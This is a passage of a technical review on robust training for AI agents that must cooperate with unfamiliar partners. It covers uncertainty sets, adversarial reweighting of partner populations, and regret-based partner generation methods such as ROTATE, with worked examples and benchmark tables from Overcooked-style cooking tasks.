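The set sizes that were interchangeable in the two-type game now lead to opposite choices.

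| Set | Rare-convention share in plan A's worst mix | Worst case of plan A | Worst case of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ρ = 1/3 | 37% | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | 35% | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | 27% | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.25 | 20% | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Plan A fails completely with only a few partners, while plan B falls moderately short with half of them. Gotoh and colleagues explain such reversals using worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst case deteriorates as the uncertainty set begins to grow from size zero. They show that this rate is always a measure of the spread of outcomes under the nominal model, but which measure depends on the set. For chi-squared and other smooth divergences, it is the standard deviation, which is 2.2 for plan A and 2.5 for plan B. For total variation, it is the range between the best and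 worst outcomes, which is 10 for plan A and 5 for plan B. Unlike the range, the standard deviation depends on how rare a bad outcome is.

The preferred plan depends on the set's size as well as its shape. The chi-squared worst case favors plan B once ρ exceeds about 1.3, and conditional value at risk does so once α falls below one sixth. As the sets grow toward the set of all mixes, they all come to favor plan B. At moderate sizes, though, the chi-squared set, despite being a standard choice, is a poor one for a designer who can't accept complete failure with one partner in twenty, because it favors the plan that fails this way.

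A designer who has no nominal mix but knows some average can use what Kuhn and colleagues call a moment set, which contains, for example, every distribution with a given mean. They warn that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets tend to include implausible ones. If partners' average skill is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the set includes both a population where everyone scores 5 and one split evenly between novices who score 0 and experts who score 10.

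### Moving weight to partners outside the population

Some uncertainty sets can never give weight to a partner whose nominal weight is zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) calls it "popping" when a scenario with zero nominal probability gains weight in the worst case. Conditional value at risk rules this out because its cap on the weight of such a partner is also zero. The chi-squared set rules it out too, at any radius. A designer who uses either set and gives right-types a nominal weight of zero has in effect removed them from the support.

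Contamination and total variation do permit popping, and if the designer places no limit on ν, the extra weight can go to partners outside the training population. But the amount of radius this uses doesn't depend on how much the outsiders resemble the training partners. Replacing a left-type with a slightly slower left-type uses as much of the radius as replacing it with a partner whose behavior is unrecognizable.

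A Wasserstein set contains every mix of partners that can be reached from the reference distribution within a fixed limit on work. Kuhn and colleagues compare this work to the least effort needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. For partners, it is the amount of weight moved times the distance it travels, so larger changes in behavior use up more of the limit. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a limit of zero leaves only the reference distribution, while a limit at least as large as the greatest distance between any two scenarios protects against every scenario.

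Suppose left-types and right-types are a distance of 1 apart. If the adversary can use only these two types, ALONE overtakes LEFT at a budget of 0.3, just as with total variation. Now suppose the adversary can also use hesitant left-types, which are absent from the training population but only 0.2 away from ordinary left-types. LEFT scores 4 with them. Turning half of all partners from ordinary into hesitant left-types requires a budget of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and lowers LEFT's average from 9 to 6. ALONE still scores 6, so it now overtakes LEFT at a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

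This approach depends on a distance between partners, which the designer has to supply. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it the ground cost and list how well it is specified among the factors that decide whether such methods work. There is no obvious way to define it for partners. The designer could count how often two partners act differently in the same situation, but that would place two cooks close together if they differ only in which way they step around a counter, even though this difference can ruin the team's score. A distance based on team scores would place those cooks far apart, but measuring it requires many games. The adversary also needs some way to produce the outside partners, or training can't include them.

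### Which partners are possible at all

Including every partner in the support can remove the agent's protection. Suppose the support contains a partner with whom every policy scores 0, and no score is negative. Under contamination, the worst case of every policy is then (1 − ρ) · U(π,β₀). This ranks policies as the nominal average does, so LEFT beats ALONE at any ρ below 1, and the agent has no protection against right-types. Regret again avoids the problem, and ALONE still overtakes LEFT at ρ = 1/3. A designer who uses scores instead of regret has to exclude partners with whom every policy scores 0.

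The most direct way is to require competence, meaning that at least one policy must reach a stated minimum score with the partner. A minimum of 5 removes the partner who abandoned the task and keeps left-types and right-types. It still admits partners that nobody will ever meet, such as one who cooperates only after the ego agent has turned around three times. It also excludes real people who are too inexperienced for any policy to reach the minimum with them, and who may need help most.

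The uncertainty set can also be limited to rational partners. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) do this for repeated games in which each player has private payoffs. They assume that every partner does almost as well over the whole game as it would have by repeating any single action against the other player's actual moves. They also assume that any two members of the population, when paired, do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

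Loftin and colleagues prove that these assumptions are not enough for cooperation with strangers. They describe a population whose members open each game with a coded sequence of moves that reveals their private payoffs. Members who recognize each other's code then follow an agreed solution. If the opening moves don't fit the code, a member switches to a cautious learning rule for the rest of the game. Every member is rational and cooperates with every other member, but a newcomer who doesn't know the code can't cooperate with them.

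The newcomer can learn the code by watching members play with each other. The number of recordings it needs to copy them for a whole game grows exponentially with the game's length. Loftin and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if the newcomer imitates a member only until a good joint solution emerges and then commits to that solution. This works because a rational partner will either stay with the solution or switch to something better. If the members are rational but don't do well together, even unlimited recordings may not help, since the whole population may have settled on a poor equilibrium.

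Requiring partners to be rational thus allows too many conventions. If rationality is judged by the team's score, the requirement also excludes many real people, including the cook who fetches only tomatoes regardless of the orders. Limiting the support to partners with human-like biases includes that cook, but the designer has to anticipate each bias. A model fitted to recorded human play avoids this problem, but it leaves out people unlike those in the recordings. If those people were recorded playing with other people, it also leaves out the ways people change their behavior around a machine.

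None of these limits is safe by itself, but they can be combined. For example, a designer could use recordings to choose the nominal mix, and use a competence requirement to decide which other partners the adversary may use.

### Protecting groups of partners

Sorting partners into groups is a middle option between protecting against each partner separately and trusting a single nominal mix. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to tasks in general. Its model draws a group at random, then draws a task from that group with fixed probabilities. The agent observes neither the group nor the task, but updates a belief about the group during the episode. The adversary can distort this belief within a total-variation set, but can't change the task probabilities within a group.

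Suppose half of the left-types are fast and half are slow, and LEFT scores 12 with the fast ones and 8 with the slow ones. With 10% right-types, LEFT still averages 9. An adversary who can move 0.3 of the weight between groups replaces average left-types with right-types, which lowers the score by 3, to 6. An adversary who can move the same weight between individual types replaces only fast left-types, which lowers the score to 5.4. Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same radius, the worst case over groups is never lower than the worst case over individual tasks.

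The figure is higher because the adversary has fewer options, which does not mean that the agent is safer. The agent has no protection if slow left-types become more common. Grouping makes sense if the designer knows which partners resemble each other and is mainly unsure how common each group is.

Xu and colleagues ran one test with teammates, in a football simulator where the agent controls one attacker at a time and built-in programs control the other players. The tasks are grouped by whether the players behave like central midfielders or center backs, and tasks within a group differ in how capable the players are. The agent trained with group-level protection reached a higher average return than one trained to guard against individual tasks, and it coped better with errors in its beliefs. In a separate test with a simulated running robot, raising the radius to 0.2 made the agent more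 robust, but values of 0.25 or more tended to make training unstable.

### Sets of transition rules

Research on distributionally robust Markov games also trains several agents for a worst case, but the uncertainty is about the world rather than the partners. A Markov game is a task in which several agents act at once and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities for each time step, state and joint action. The adversary can choose from each set independently. Without this independence, known as rectangularity, finding the best policy can be computationally intractable.

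When the ego agent treats its partner as part of the environment, the partner's policy also affects the transitions. A robust Markov game can therefore represent unfamiliar partners as uncertainty about the transitions, but uncertainty sets built separately for each state ignore correlations in a partner's behavior across states. For example, somebody who keeps right in one corridor will probably keep right in the next.

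Suppose the ego agent plays the small game twice with the same partner and can see after the first round which way the partner went. If the partner's type is fixed, the agent can play ALONE in the first round and match the partner in the second, which guarantees 6 + 10 = 16 points. If each round has its own uncertainty set, the adversary can switch the partner's type between rounds, so what the agent learned in the first round doesn't help it in the second. The best guarantee is then 6 + 6 = 12, and the agent has no reason to pay attention to its partner. This caution would be justified if partners changed convention from one moment to the next, but most people are more consistent.

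Robust Markov games also usually compute the policies of all agents together. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that share a single reward. Value factorization trains such a team so that each agent can choose its own best action from what it has seen, and these choices together form the best joint action. Qu and colleagues show that this breaks down if each agent prepares for its own worst case, because the transitions that are worst for one agent may not be worst for the team. They instead have all agents prepare for the same worst case, the one that most reduces the team's return.

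They prove that if the real environment lies in the set, the team's actual return will be at least its calculated worst case. In simulations of building climate control and the strategy game StarCraft II, their agents did better than non-robust versions when conditions differed from training. However, the agents had trained with one another, so these results cover changes in the environment but not new teammates.

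The distinction between support and radius reappears in this work. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent may never learn a robust policy if the worst case leads to states that don't occur in its training environment. In the paper's example, the expected loss per game doesn't shrink toward zero however many games the agent plays. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) therefore allows only transitions possible under the nominal rules. Lu and colleagues show that limiting the ratio between worst-case and nominal probabilities also solves the problem. Conditional value at risk has the same kind of ceiling, and in both cases anything with a nominal probability of zero stays impossible.

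## Reweighting a fixed population toward the hardest partners

A designer can fix the uncertainty set before training starts, but the worst mix in it changes as the agent learns. In the small game, right-types are the hardest partners for an agent that plays LEFT, but if it switches to RIGHT, left-types become the hardest. The partner weights therefore have to change along with the policy during training. Villin and colleagues use gradient descent-ascent, a general method for games in which one side tries to lower a quantity and the other tries to raise it.

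### How the weights move

Training starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Play games to estimate the agent's score U(π,σ) with each partner.
2. Subtract a small step size η times that score from the partner's weight. To minimize regret instead, add η times the regret R(π,σ).
3. Replace the resulting numbers, which usually no longer add up to 1, with the nearest valid probabilities. Mathematicians call this projection. It shifts all the weights by the same amount and sets any that would be negative to zero.
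4. Adjust the policy to raise its average score under the mix.

The second step can use the scores directly because U(π,β) is a weighted sum of them. Adding a little weight to a partner changes the average in proportion to the score with that partner, so the average falls fastest when the best-scoring partners lose the most weight.

Suppose the agent in the small game plays LEFT and the step size is 0.02. LEFT scores 10 with left-types and 0 with right-types, so the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.3 for left-types and 0.5 − 0.02 × 0 = 0.5 for right-types. These add up to 0.8, so the projection adds 0.1 to each, giving 0.4 and 0.6. Under the new mix, LEFT averages 4, while RIGHT and ALONE both average 6. If the agent changes to ALONE, it scores the same with both types, so the projection cancels the next step and the mix doesn't change. If it changes to RIGHT, the next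 step restores equal weights, under which ALONE is the best choice.

The regret version takes the same first step here, because the best possible score is 10 with both types. The two versions differ once the population includes the third partner, with whom every choice scores 1. If all three partners start with a weight of one third, one step based on scores raises the third partner's weight to 0.39, although the agent has nothing to learn from that partner, while one step based on regret lowers it to 0.27.

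A neural network changes gradually, and the mix and the policy can keep shifting in response to each other for a long time. The algorithm therefore returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds rather than the last one. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved convergence for a class of simple policies when each partner presents a single-agent task. Villin and colleagues go beyond this case by also including the agent paired with its own copy as a possible team. For these games they use older, frozen copies, which only approximate a single-agent task.

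With large networks, measuring the score with every partner in every round takes a lot of compute. Villin and colleagues instead play a batch of games with partners drawn from the current mix. A partner whose weight reached zero would drop out of these batches, and the designer wouldn't notice if the agent forgot how to work with it. To prevent this, they pick the team at random in 5% of draws, regardless of the mix. With ten partners and the agent's own copy, each appears on average in at least one game in 220. In the terms of the previous section, this floor shrinks Δ, the set of all mixes, to a contamination set around equal weights, with ρ = 0.95.

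### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game small enough to compute every score and gradient exactly. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The ego agent can base each move on all earlier moves. Each player has its own score, so the game is not purely cooperative.

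The nine training partners follow simple rules. One always cooperates, one always defects and one acts at random. Two copy the agent's last move and two do the opposite. In each of these pairs, one partner opens with cooperation and the other with defection. Of the last two, one cooperates until the agent defects and the other defects until the agent cooperates. The 512 test partners are randomized variations on these nine, and their probability of cooperating in any situation differs by less than 25 percentage points from that of some training partner.

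| Training method | Training: average score | Lowest score | Largest regret | Test: average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
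| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| None (random moves) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

On the training partners, each of the first three methods does best on the measure it optimizes, as the theory predicts. Minimax regret looks like the best compromise, since it lowers the average score by 0.31 points compared with equal weights but cuts the largest regret by 1.18. Self-play and fictitious play, in which the agent trains with earlier versions of itself, do worse than random moves on every measure.

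The maximin agent mostly defects, even with partners that would cooperate. Its hardest training partner always defects, so no agent can score more than 3 against it. The adversary moves the weight to that partner, so the agent stops training with cooperators and never learns how to respond to them. The objective doesn't correct this, because an agent that defects in the first round against a cooperating partner already has 5 points, and nothing it does later can bring its score below the guaranteed 3.

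This ignorance lowers the agent's score. With the partner who opens with cooperation and then copies the agent's last move, constant defection earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while defecting, cooperating and defecting again earns 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. Villin and colleagues suggest that a policy with the same worst-case score could have a better average and a lower worst-case regret. A better average is possible, but a lower worst-case regret isn't if the agent's own copy counts as a partner. To earn 3 points against a constant defector, the agent must defect in every round in which it has seen only defection. Two such agents will defect on each other throughout and earn 3 each, when each could have earned 12 by cooperating, which gives the regret of 9 in the table.

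The designer could improve the average by keeping some cooperators in training, as the 5% floor does, or by using Beukman and colleagues' series of games, which optimizes behavior in situations that the worst-case partners never produce.

The maximin agent also has the highest average on the test partners. Villin and colleagues take this as evidence that a best response to a population isn't the most robust choice for new partners, but the noise in the test partners may explain much of the result. With noise, a partner that would otherwise always defect may cooperate in up to a quarter of the rounds, and each of those rounds gives a defecting agent 5 points instead of 1. In a separate run, they varied how far the test partners could differ from the training partners. The equal-weight agent's performance fell the most as the distance grew. The maximin agent's lowest score did not change, but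 that score came from games with its own copy, which the test partners don't affect.

### A higher average from worst-case training

The second experiment uses Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which two players make tomato soup and each see only the part of the kitchen around them. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners in small groups and gave them different preferences, such as how much each values its own reward compared with the team's. They made ten test partners the same way from another random start. A third set of partners came from Melting Pot, the suite of multi-agent games that includes Collaborative Cooking. They trained each method for 40 million steps on each of two kitchen layouts, with three random seeds.

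| Partners and measure | Maximin score | Minimax regret | Equal weights | Fictitious play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: average score | 266.9 | 232.0 | 209.7 | 129.9 | 124.8 |
| Training: lowest score | 225.3 | 144.3 | 96.8 | 0.2 | 15.7 |
| Training: largest regret | 266.0 | 230.7 | 357.6 | 483.5 | 460.8 |
| Test: average score | 195.7 | 172.2 | 151.4 | 152.2 | 117.4 |
| Test: lowest score | 66.0 | 65.1 | 33.6 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
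| Test: largest regret | 266.4 | 248.2 | 327.1 | 369.7 | 367.5 |
| Melting Pot: average score | 273.8 | 206.8 | 171.8 | 121.5 | 101.2 |
| Melting Pot: lowest score | 224.9 | 148.7 | 106.3 | 40.7 | 29.0 |
| Melting Pot: largest regret | 118.0 | 187.1 | 228.1 | 294.8 | 293.4 |

Both worst-case methods beat equal weighting on all nine measures. All runs used the same ten training partners and the same ten test partners, so the three seeds don't measure how much the results depend on the choice of partners.

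The most surprising result, in the first row, is that the maximin agent averaged 57 points more over the training partners than the equal-weight agent, even though equal weighting optimizes only that average. An exact optimizer would have scored at least 266.9 under equal weights, because it could have chosen the maximin agent's policy. The equal-weight run must therefore have stopped well short of the best achievable average, and at least part of the maximin agent's advantage comes from better learning rather than from accepting a lower average in return for a better worst case.

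Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting weights act as a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks suited to what the agent can currently learn. On the Circuit layout, the equal-weight agent's lowest training score stayed close to zero, so it never learned to work with at least one partner. That partner appeared in only about one game in eleven and brought almost no reward to learn from. An adversary would have kept raising that partner's share of games until the agent improved.

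The curriculum also makes the gain in worst-case performance harder to interpret. The maximin agent's lowest training score is 128.5 points above the equal-weight agent's, but an agent that had only learned the task better might also have improved most with its weakest partner. Switching back to equal weights late in training would help separate the two effects. If the average then rose and the lowest score fell, the worst-case weights had still been protecting the lowest score late in training, as well as speeding up early learning.

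*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) tests partner selection more cleanly. Its program creates partners during training by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions, some of them biased toward particular moves. It runs ten games with each candidate and keeps those whose scores vary most from game to game, a version of learnability for tasks with outcomes other than just success or failure. Agents trained this way averaged 94.4 points with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, compared with 90.0 when the program picked candidates from the same generator at random. Most of the difference came from the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where selection added 17.4 points, compared with between 0 and 3 in each of the other four layouts.

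Selecting partners can therefore help even when the selection doesn't target the worst case, though the benefit was uneven. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found that the selected partners favored moving in one direction early in training and in the opposite direction later, perhaps because a partner who breaks the agent's expectations makes scores more variable. The adversary in the small game similarly moves weight from left-types to right-types.

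### Choosing partners by regret or by score

Erlebach and Cook (2024) use regret to choose partners in RACCOON (Regret-based Adaptive Curricula for Cooperation). Ruhdorfer and colleagues group it with other methods that use a scoring function to select training partners from a population. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) lists it among several attempts to create a regret-like objective for cooperation.

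Computing true regret requires a best response to each partner, so researchers often use estimates that need less computation. One estimate in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) is the highest score the agent has reached on a task so far minus the score it currently expects. When the tasks are partners, this estimate can miss a complete failure. An agent that has only played LEFT has never scored more than 0 with right-types, so its estimated regret with them is 0, although its true regret is 10. A program that samples partners by this estimate therefore gives right-types no priority.

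*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) picks the partner with the lowest recorded score instead of using regret. The agent trains across 6,000 kitchen layouts with earlier versions of itself as partners, and the method keeps a list of the lowest-scoring layouts for each partner. Selection by low score did better than selection by regret in all five test layouts with a simulated human partner. The paper concludes that regret doesn't suit cooperation because it ignores how well the players coordinate.

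That conclusion goes too far. In a team with a shared reward, poor coordination lowers the team's score and so raises regret. The experiment also didn't test true regret. It used an estimate that averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's own predictions, and as training went on, the regret-based program increasingly chose easy layouts. *No Regrets* found the same weakness in methods that select environments for a single agent, where the usual estimates track the agent's success rate instead of its regret. The experiment is therefore evidence against a poor estimate of regret, not against regret itself. You and colleagues acknowledge that selection by low score can pick combinations of partner and layout that are too hard for the agent to learn from.

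Minimax regret's weaker scores in Collaborative Cooking need a different explanation, because Villin and colleagues trained a separate best response to each partner. They suspect that the trained policies approximated the true best responses too roughly.

Other methods select hard partners more often without running an explicit adversary. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) samples partners with lower cooperative ability more often. It measures a partner's ability by how much the team's value rises when that partner joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes prioritizing hard partners as a smooth approximation of worst-case training.

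The approximation can fail if the priorities depend only on current scores. Suppose LEFT scored 14 with left-types instead of 10. Under equal weights it would average 7 and beat ALONE, which scores 6 with everybody. When an agent switches to ALONE, the priorities become equal again and push it back toward LEFT. Gradient descent-ascent instead keeps the weight built up in earlier steps. Once right-types hold between 57% and 60% of the weight, ALONE is the best choice and the weights stop changing.

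*Beyond Partner Diversity* nevertheless samples partners uniformly in its experiments, on the grounds that priorities add another design choice and could bring extra knowledge into a comparison between methods. But equal weighting is also a choice. If the population contains nine near-copies of a left-type and one right-type, equal weighting trains the agent for a world in which 90% of partners are left-types. The worst-case objective over all mixes gives the same answer however many near-copies there are.

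### When the agent has mastered every training partner

Reweighting can't help an agent that already plays a best response to every partner in the population. Its regret with each partner is zero, so its average regret L(π,β) is zero under any weights.

Researchers in supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples, met this problem earlier. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied group DRO, which divides the training data into known groups and minimizes the loss on the worst one. Large networks can fit every training example. Once the average training loss is close to zero, the loss on each group is too, so reweighting the groups makes no difference. The networks still generalized poorly to new examples from some groups. When Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with stronger regularization, either by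 penalizing large network weights more heavily or by stopping training early, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

An agent can reach the same point with partners if it recognizes each one early enough to play the best response. In the small game, even a perfect learner can't eliminate all regret, so the weights still matter. The agents in Collaborative Cooking weren't close to that point either. Every method's largest training regret was still above 230 points, so there was plenty of regret for the weighting to target.

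Larger networks and longer training might shrink those gaps without much improving results with new partners. The maximin agent's lowest score was 225.3 with its training partners and 66.0 with the test partners. The largest regret barely changed, so some of this drop may be due to test partners with whom no agent could have done well. Stronger regularization might also help with new partners, although the evidence from Sagawa and colleagues comes from language and image tasks. Neither regularization nor reweighting gives the agent practice with a convention missing from the population.

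## Generating hard partners that still cooperate

A designer can supply missing conventions by generating new partners while the ego agent trains. One way is to train each new partner to minimize the ego agent's score, then train the ego agent to do better with that partner. In chess, this produces strong opponents because a player can only lower the other side's result by playing well. In a cooperative game, a partner can lower the score much more easily by refusing to cooperate.

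### Why the worst partner teaches nothing

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. The ego agent plays A or B, and its partner plays C, D or E. A works with C, and B works with D, but E scores −1 whatever the ego agent does. A partner trained to minimize the score always plays E. The ego agent can't improve on −1, so it never learns to handle a partner that plays D when it expected C.

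Maximizing regret removes the reward for refusing to cooperate at all, but it can still favor a bad partner over a good one. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which the partner can play X, which scores 5 whatever the ego agent does, or Y, which scores 1 if the ego agent plays A and 0 if it plays B. Regret with X is always zero, while regret with Y equals the probability that the ego agent plays B. The partner that maximizes regret therefore plays Y, even though the ego agent can score at most 1 with it.

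An objective for generating partners rewards sabotage if a partner can raise it by making good teamwork impossible. A few such partners may do little harm in a fixed population, but a generator can produce them without limit. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the reward for sabotage.

### Paying partners to be competent

ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues, alternates between two phases. In the first, the ego agent's policy π stays frozen while a new partner σ learns to maximize regret plus a bonus for competence. Writing S(σ) for the best response's score with σ, the simplest version of this objective is

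R(π,σ) + λ · S(σ).

A second network learns the best response at the same time. In the second phase, the new partner joins a buffer of all earlier partners, and the ego agent trains with partners from that buffer. The two phases repeat 20 or 30 times.

Regret is S(σ) − U(π,σ), so the objective equals (1 + λ) · S(σ) − U(π,σ). With λ = 4, a partner that gives up one point of its own best possible score raises the objective only if the ego agent's score falls by more than five points. In the game with X and Y, any λ above ¼ makes the partner play X.

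The weight λ also guarantees a minimum level of competence. Let S_max be the highest score that any team can reach, and U_min the lowest score that any partner can inflict on the current ego agent. The generator could always choose a partner whose best score is S_max. Regret is never negative, so the objective would then be at least λ · S_max. The partner that maximizes the objective must do at least as well:

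(1 + λ) · S(σ) − U(π,σ) ≥ λ · S_max.

Since U(π,σ) is at least U_min, it follows that

S(σ) ≥ (λ · S_max + U_min) / (1 + λ).

A designer who wants every partner to allow a score of at least K, where K is below S_max, can therefore choose

λ ≥ (K − U_min) / (S_max − K).

If the best score is 10, the lowest is 0 and the required competence is 8, λ must be at least 8/2 = 4. Requiring a competence of 9 raises the minimum λ to 9, and requiring 9.5 raises it to 19, so regret has almost no influence on the objective when partners must be near-perfect. The guarantee holds for a partner that exactly maximizes the objective, and training may not find one. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, 2 of the 30 generated partners did nothing.

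### Partners who cooperate only at first

The bound covers the score from the start of the game. A partner can satisfy it and still ruin games with the ego agent by cooperating only while the game goes as it would with the best response.

Suppose a partner and its best response score 10 together. The ego agent strays from their routine halfway through, when the team could still earn 5 points, and the team earns 3 of them. If the partner instead quits at that moment, the ego agent's total falls by 3. The best response never strays, so it still scores 10. The objective rises by 3, and no value of λ prevents this, because S(σ) hasn't changed.

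ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from situations throughout the game. It adds two averages:

- the average of R + λ₁ · S over situations that the partner reaches with the ego agent
- the average of R + λ₂ · S over situations that the partner reaches with its best response.

Here R and S count only the points still to come. In the example, quitting halfway reduces the best response's remaining score from 5 to 0 and the regret from 2 to 0. With λ₁ = 4, that situation's contribution drops from 2 + 4 × 5 = 22 to 0. Quitting still adds 3 to the contribution of each situation before the ego agent strayed, so it could raise the total if those situations were far more common than later ones. A larger λ₁ makes this less likely.

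To measure these quantities, the program stores situations from games with the ego agent and lets the best response take over from there. It also puts the ego agent into games that the best response began. These swaps make it harder for a partner to use a coded opening, like the one in Loftin and colleagues' example, to decide whom to help.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the partner's competence in this version, but only on average over the situations that come up. With both weights at 4, the average must be at least 80% of the way from the lowest value to the highest. In theory, a partner could still be perfect in four fifths of those situations and useless in the rest.

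Wang and colleagues tested the objective in a five-round game with three actions: H, T and S. The team earns 1 point if both players choose H or both choose T, and nothing if one chooses H and the other chooses T. If either player chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends. Each round has four outcomes that let the game continue, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 non-terminal states in which the partner must choose an action.

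A partner trained only on regret measured from the start of the game was almost certain to choose S in more than a third of these states, while ROTATE's partner almost never chose it in any of them. Adding a competence bonus only at the start helped, but even with λ = 5 the average probability of S was 0.21. When regret covered the whole game, setting λ₁ to 3 and λ₂ to 0 brought the average down to zero, while setting λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 5 left it at 0.08. These averages weight all 341 states equally, including any that rarely come up, so they are not the share of games that end in sabotage.

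### ROTATE with held-out partners

Wang and colleagues then ran ROTATE on six tasks: the five original Overcooked layouts and Level-Based Foraging, where two agents on a small grid must stand together to pick up each of three apples. For each task they prepared 9 to 13 test partners that the ego agent had never trained with. Some were self-play agents, others were hand-written programs, and the rest came from a method that trains each partner to work well with one matched agent but poorly with others.

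Two of the baselines, minimax return and PAIRED, are adversarial. Minimax return uses the same loop as ROTATE but trains each partner to minimize the ego agent's score. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues designed for generating environments, trains the ego agent, a regret-maximizing partner and that partner's best response together, and keeps no buffer. CoMeDi trains partners one by one, and each learns to score poorly with the earlier partner it is most compatible with. It also rewards good play from situations that arise when that earlier partner and the new partner's best response take turns at random.

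COLE instead trains each new agent to cooperate with a mix of agents from the population, weighted toward those that are hardest to work with. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the population as a network in which agents are linked by their scores with one another. Because new agents are rewarded only for scoring well, they have no incentive to sabotage their partners, but nothing pushes them toward unfamiliar conventions either. The earlier *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023) notes that the method is restricted to two-player games.

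The table gives average scores with the held-out partners. For foraging, the score is the percentage of food collected.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | COLE | Fictitious Co-Play | PAIRED | Minimax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 127.1 | 129.0 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 172.7 | 181.6 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
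| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 78.3 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

ROTATE has the best average on five of the six tasks, although it leads CoMeDi by less than 4 points on three of them. The exception is Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. An uncooperative partner can't reduce the score to zero there, so the ego agent still learns to cook, and working independently is a good strategy. Training with uncooperative partners fails badly in foraging and Forced Coordination, where no agent can score alone.

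ROTATE also has the highest score with its worst held-out partner on the same five tasks. But in Cramped Room that score is only 34% of the estimated best possible with that partner, and in the other Overcooked layouts it is 39% to 56%. Some of its leads over other methods are tiny, such as 39% against PAIRED's 38% in Counter Circuit. Robustness to the worst partner is still far from solved, even in small kitchens with about ten test partners.

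The benchmarks are weaker evidence for measuring regret throughout the game than the five-round game is. When Wang and colleagues measured regret and competence only from the start of the game, the competence bonus closed part of the gap to full ROTATE on four of the six tasks. Their explanation is that the bonus is enough to curb sabotage in these particular tasks.

They also found that the most cooperative partners are not always the best to train with. Raising the competence weights generally raised the ego agent's scores in training, because its partners became easier to work with. With held-out partners, high weights worked best in foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, but intermediate weights worked best in the other three tasks. This is probably because a very large weight makes the regret term negligible. The generator then mostly trains skilled partners and isn't rewarded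 for finding conventions that the ego agent hasn't learned.

The designer can't use the theorem to choose the weight, because it describes how competent the partners will be without establishing what level of competence they should have. The chosen values of λ₁ ranged from 2 in Counter Circuit to 10 in Coordination Ring.

In Counter Circuit, where the cooks can walk around a long central counter or pass things across it, the generated partners followed seven recognizable conventions. In one, the partner passed onions across the counter, and in another it received and cooked them. In three others it specialized in carrying onions, each time along a different route, and in the last two it worked mostly alone. Wang and colleagues saw no blocking or hoarding. They also replaced some of the best responses' moves with random ones, which should make the score drop suddenly if a partner is waiting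 for a coded signal. The average score in Counter Circuit instead fell gradually, from 141 with no random moves to 102 when half were random.

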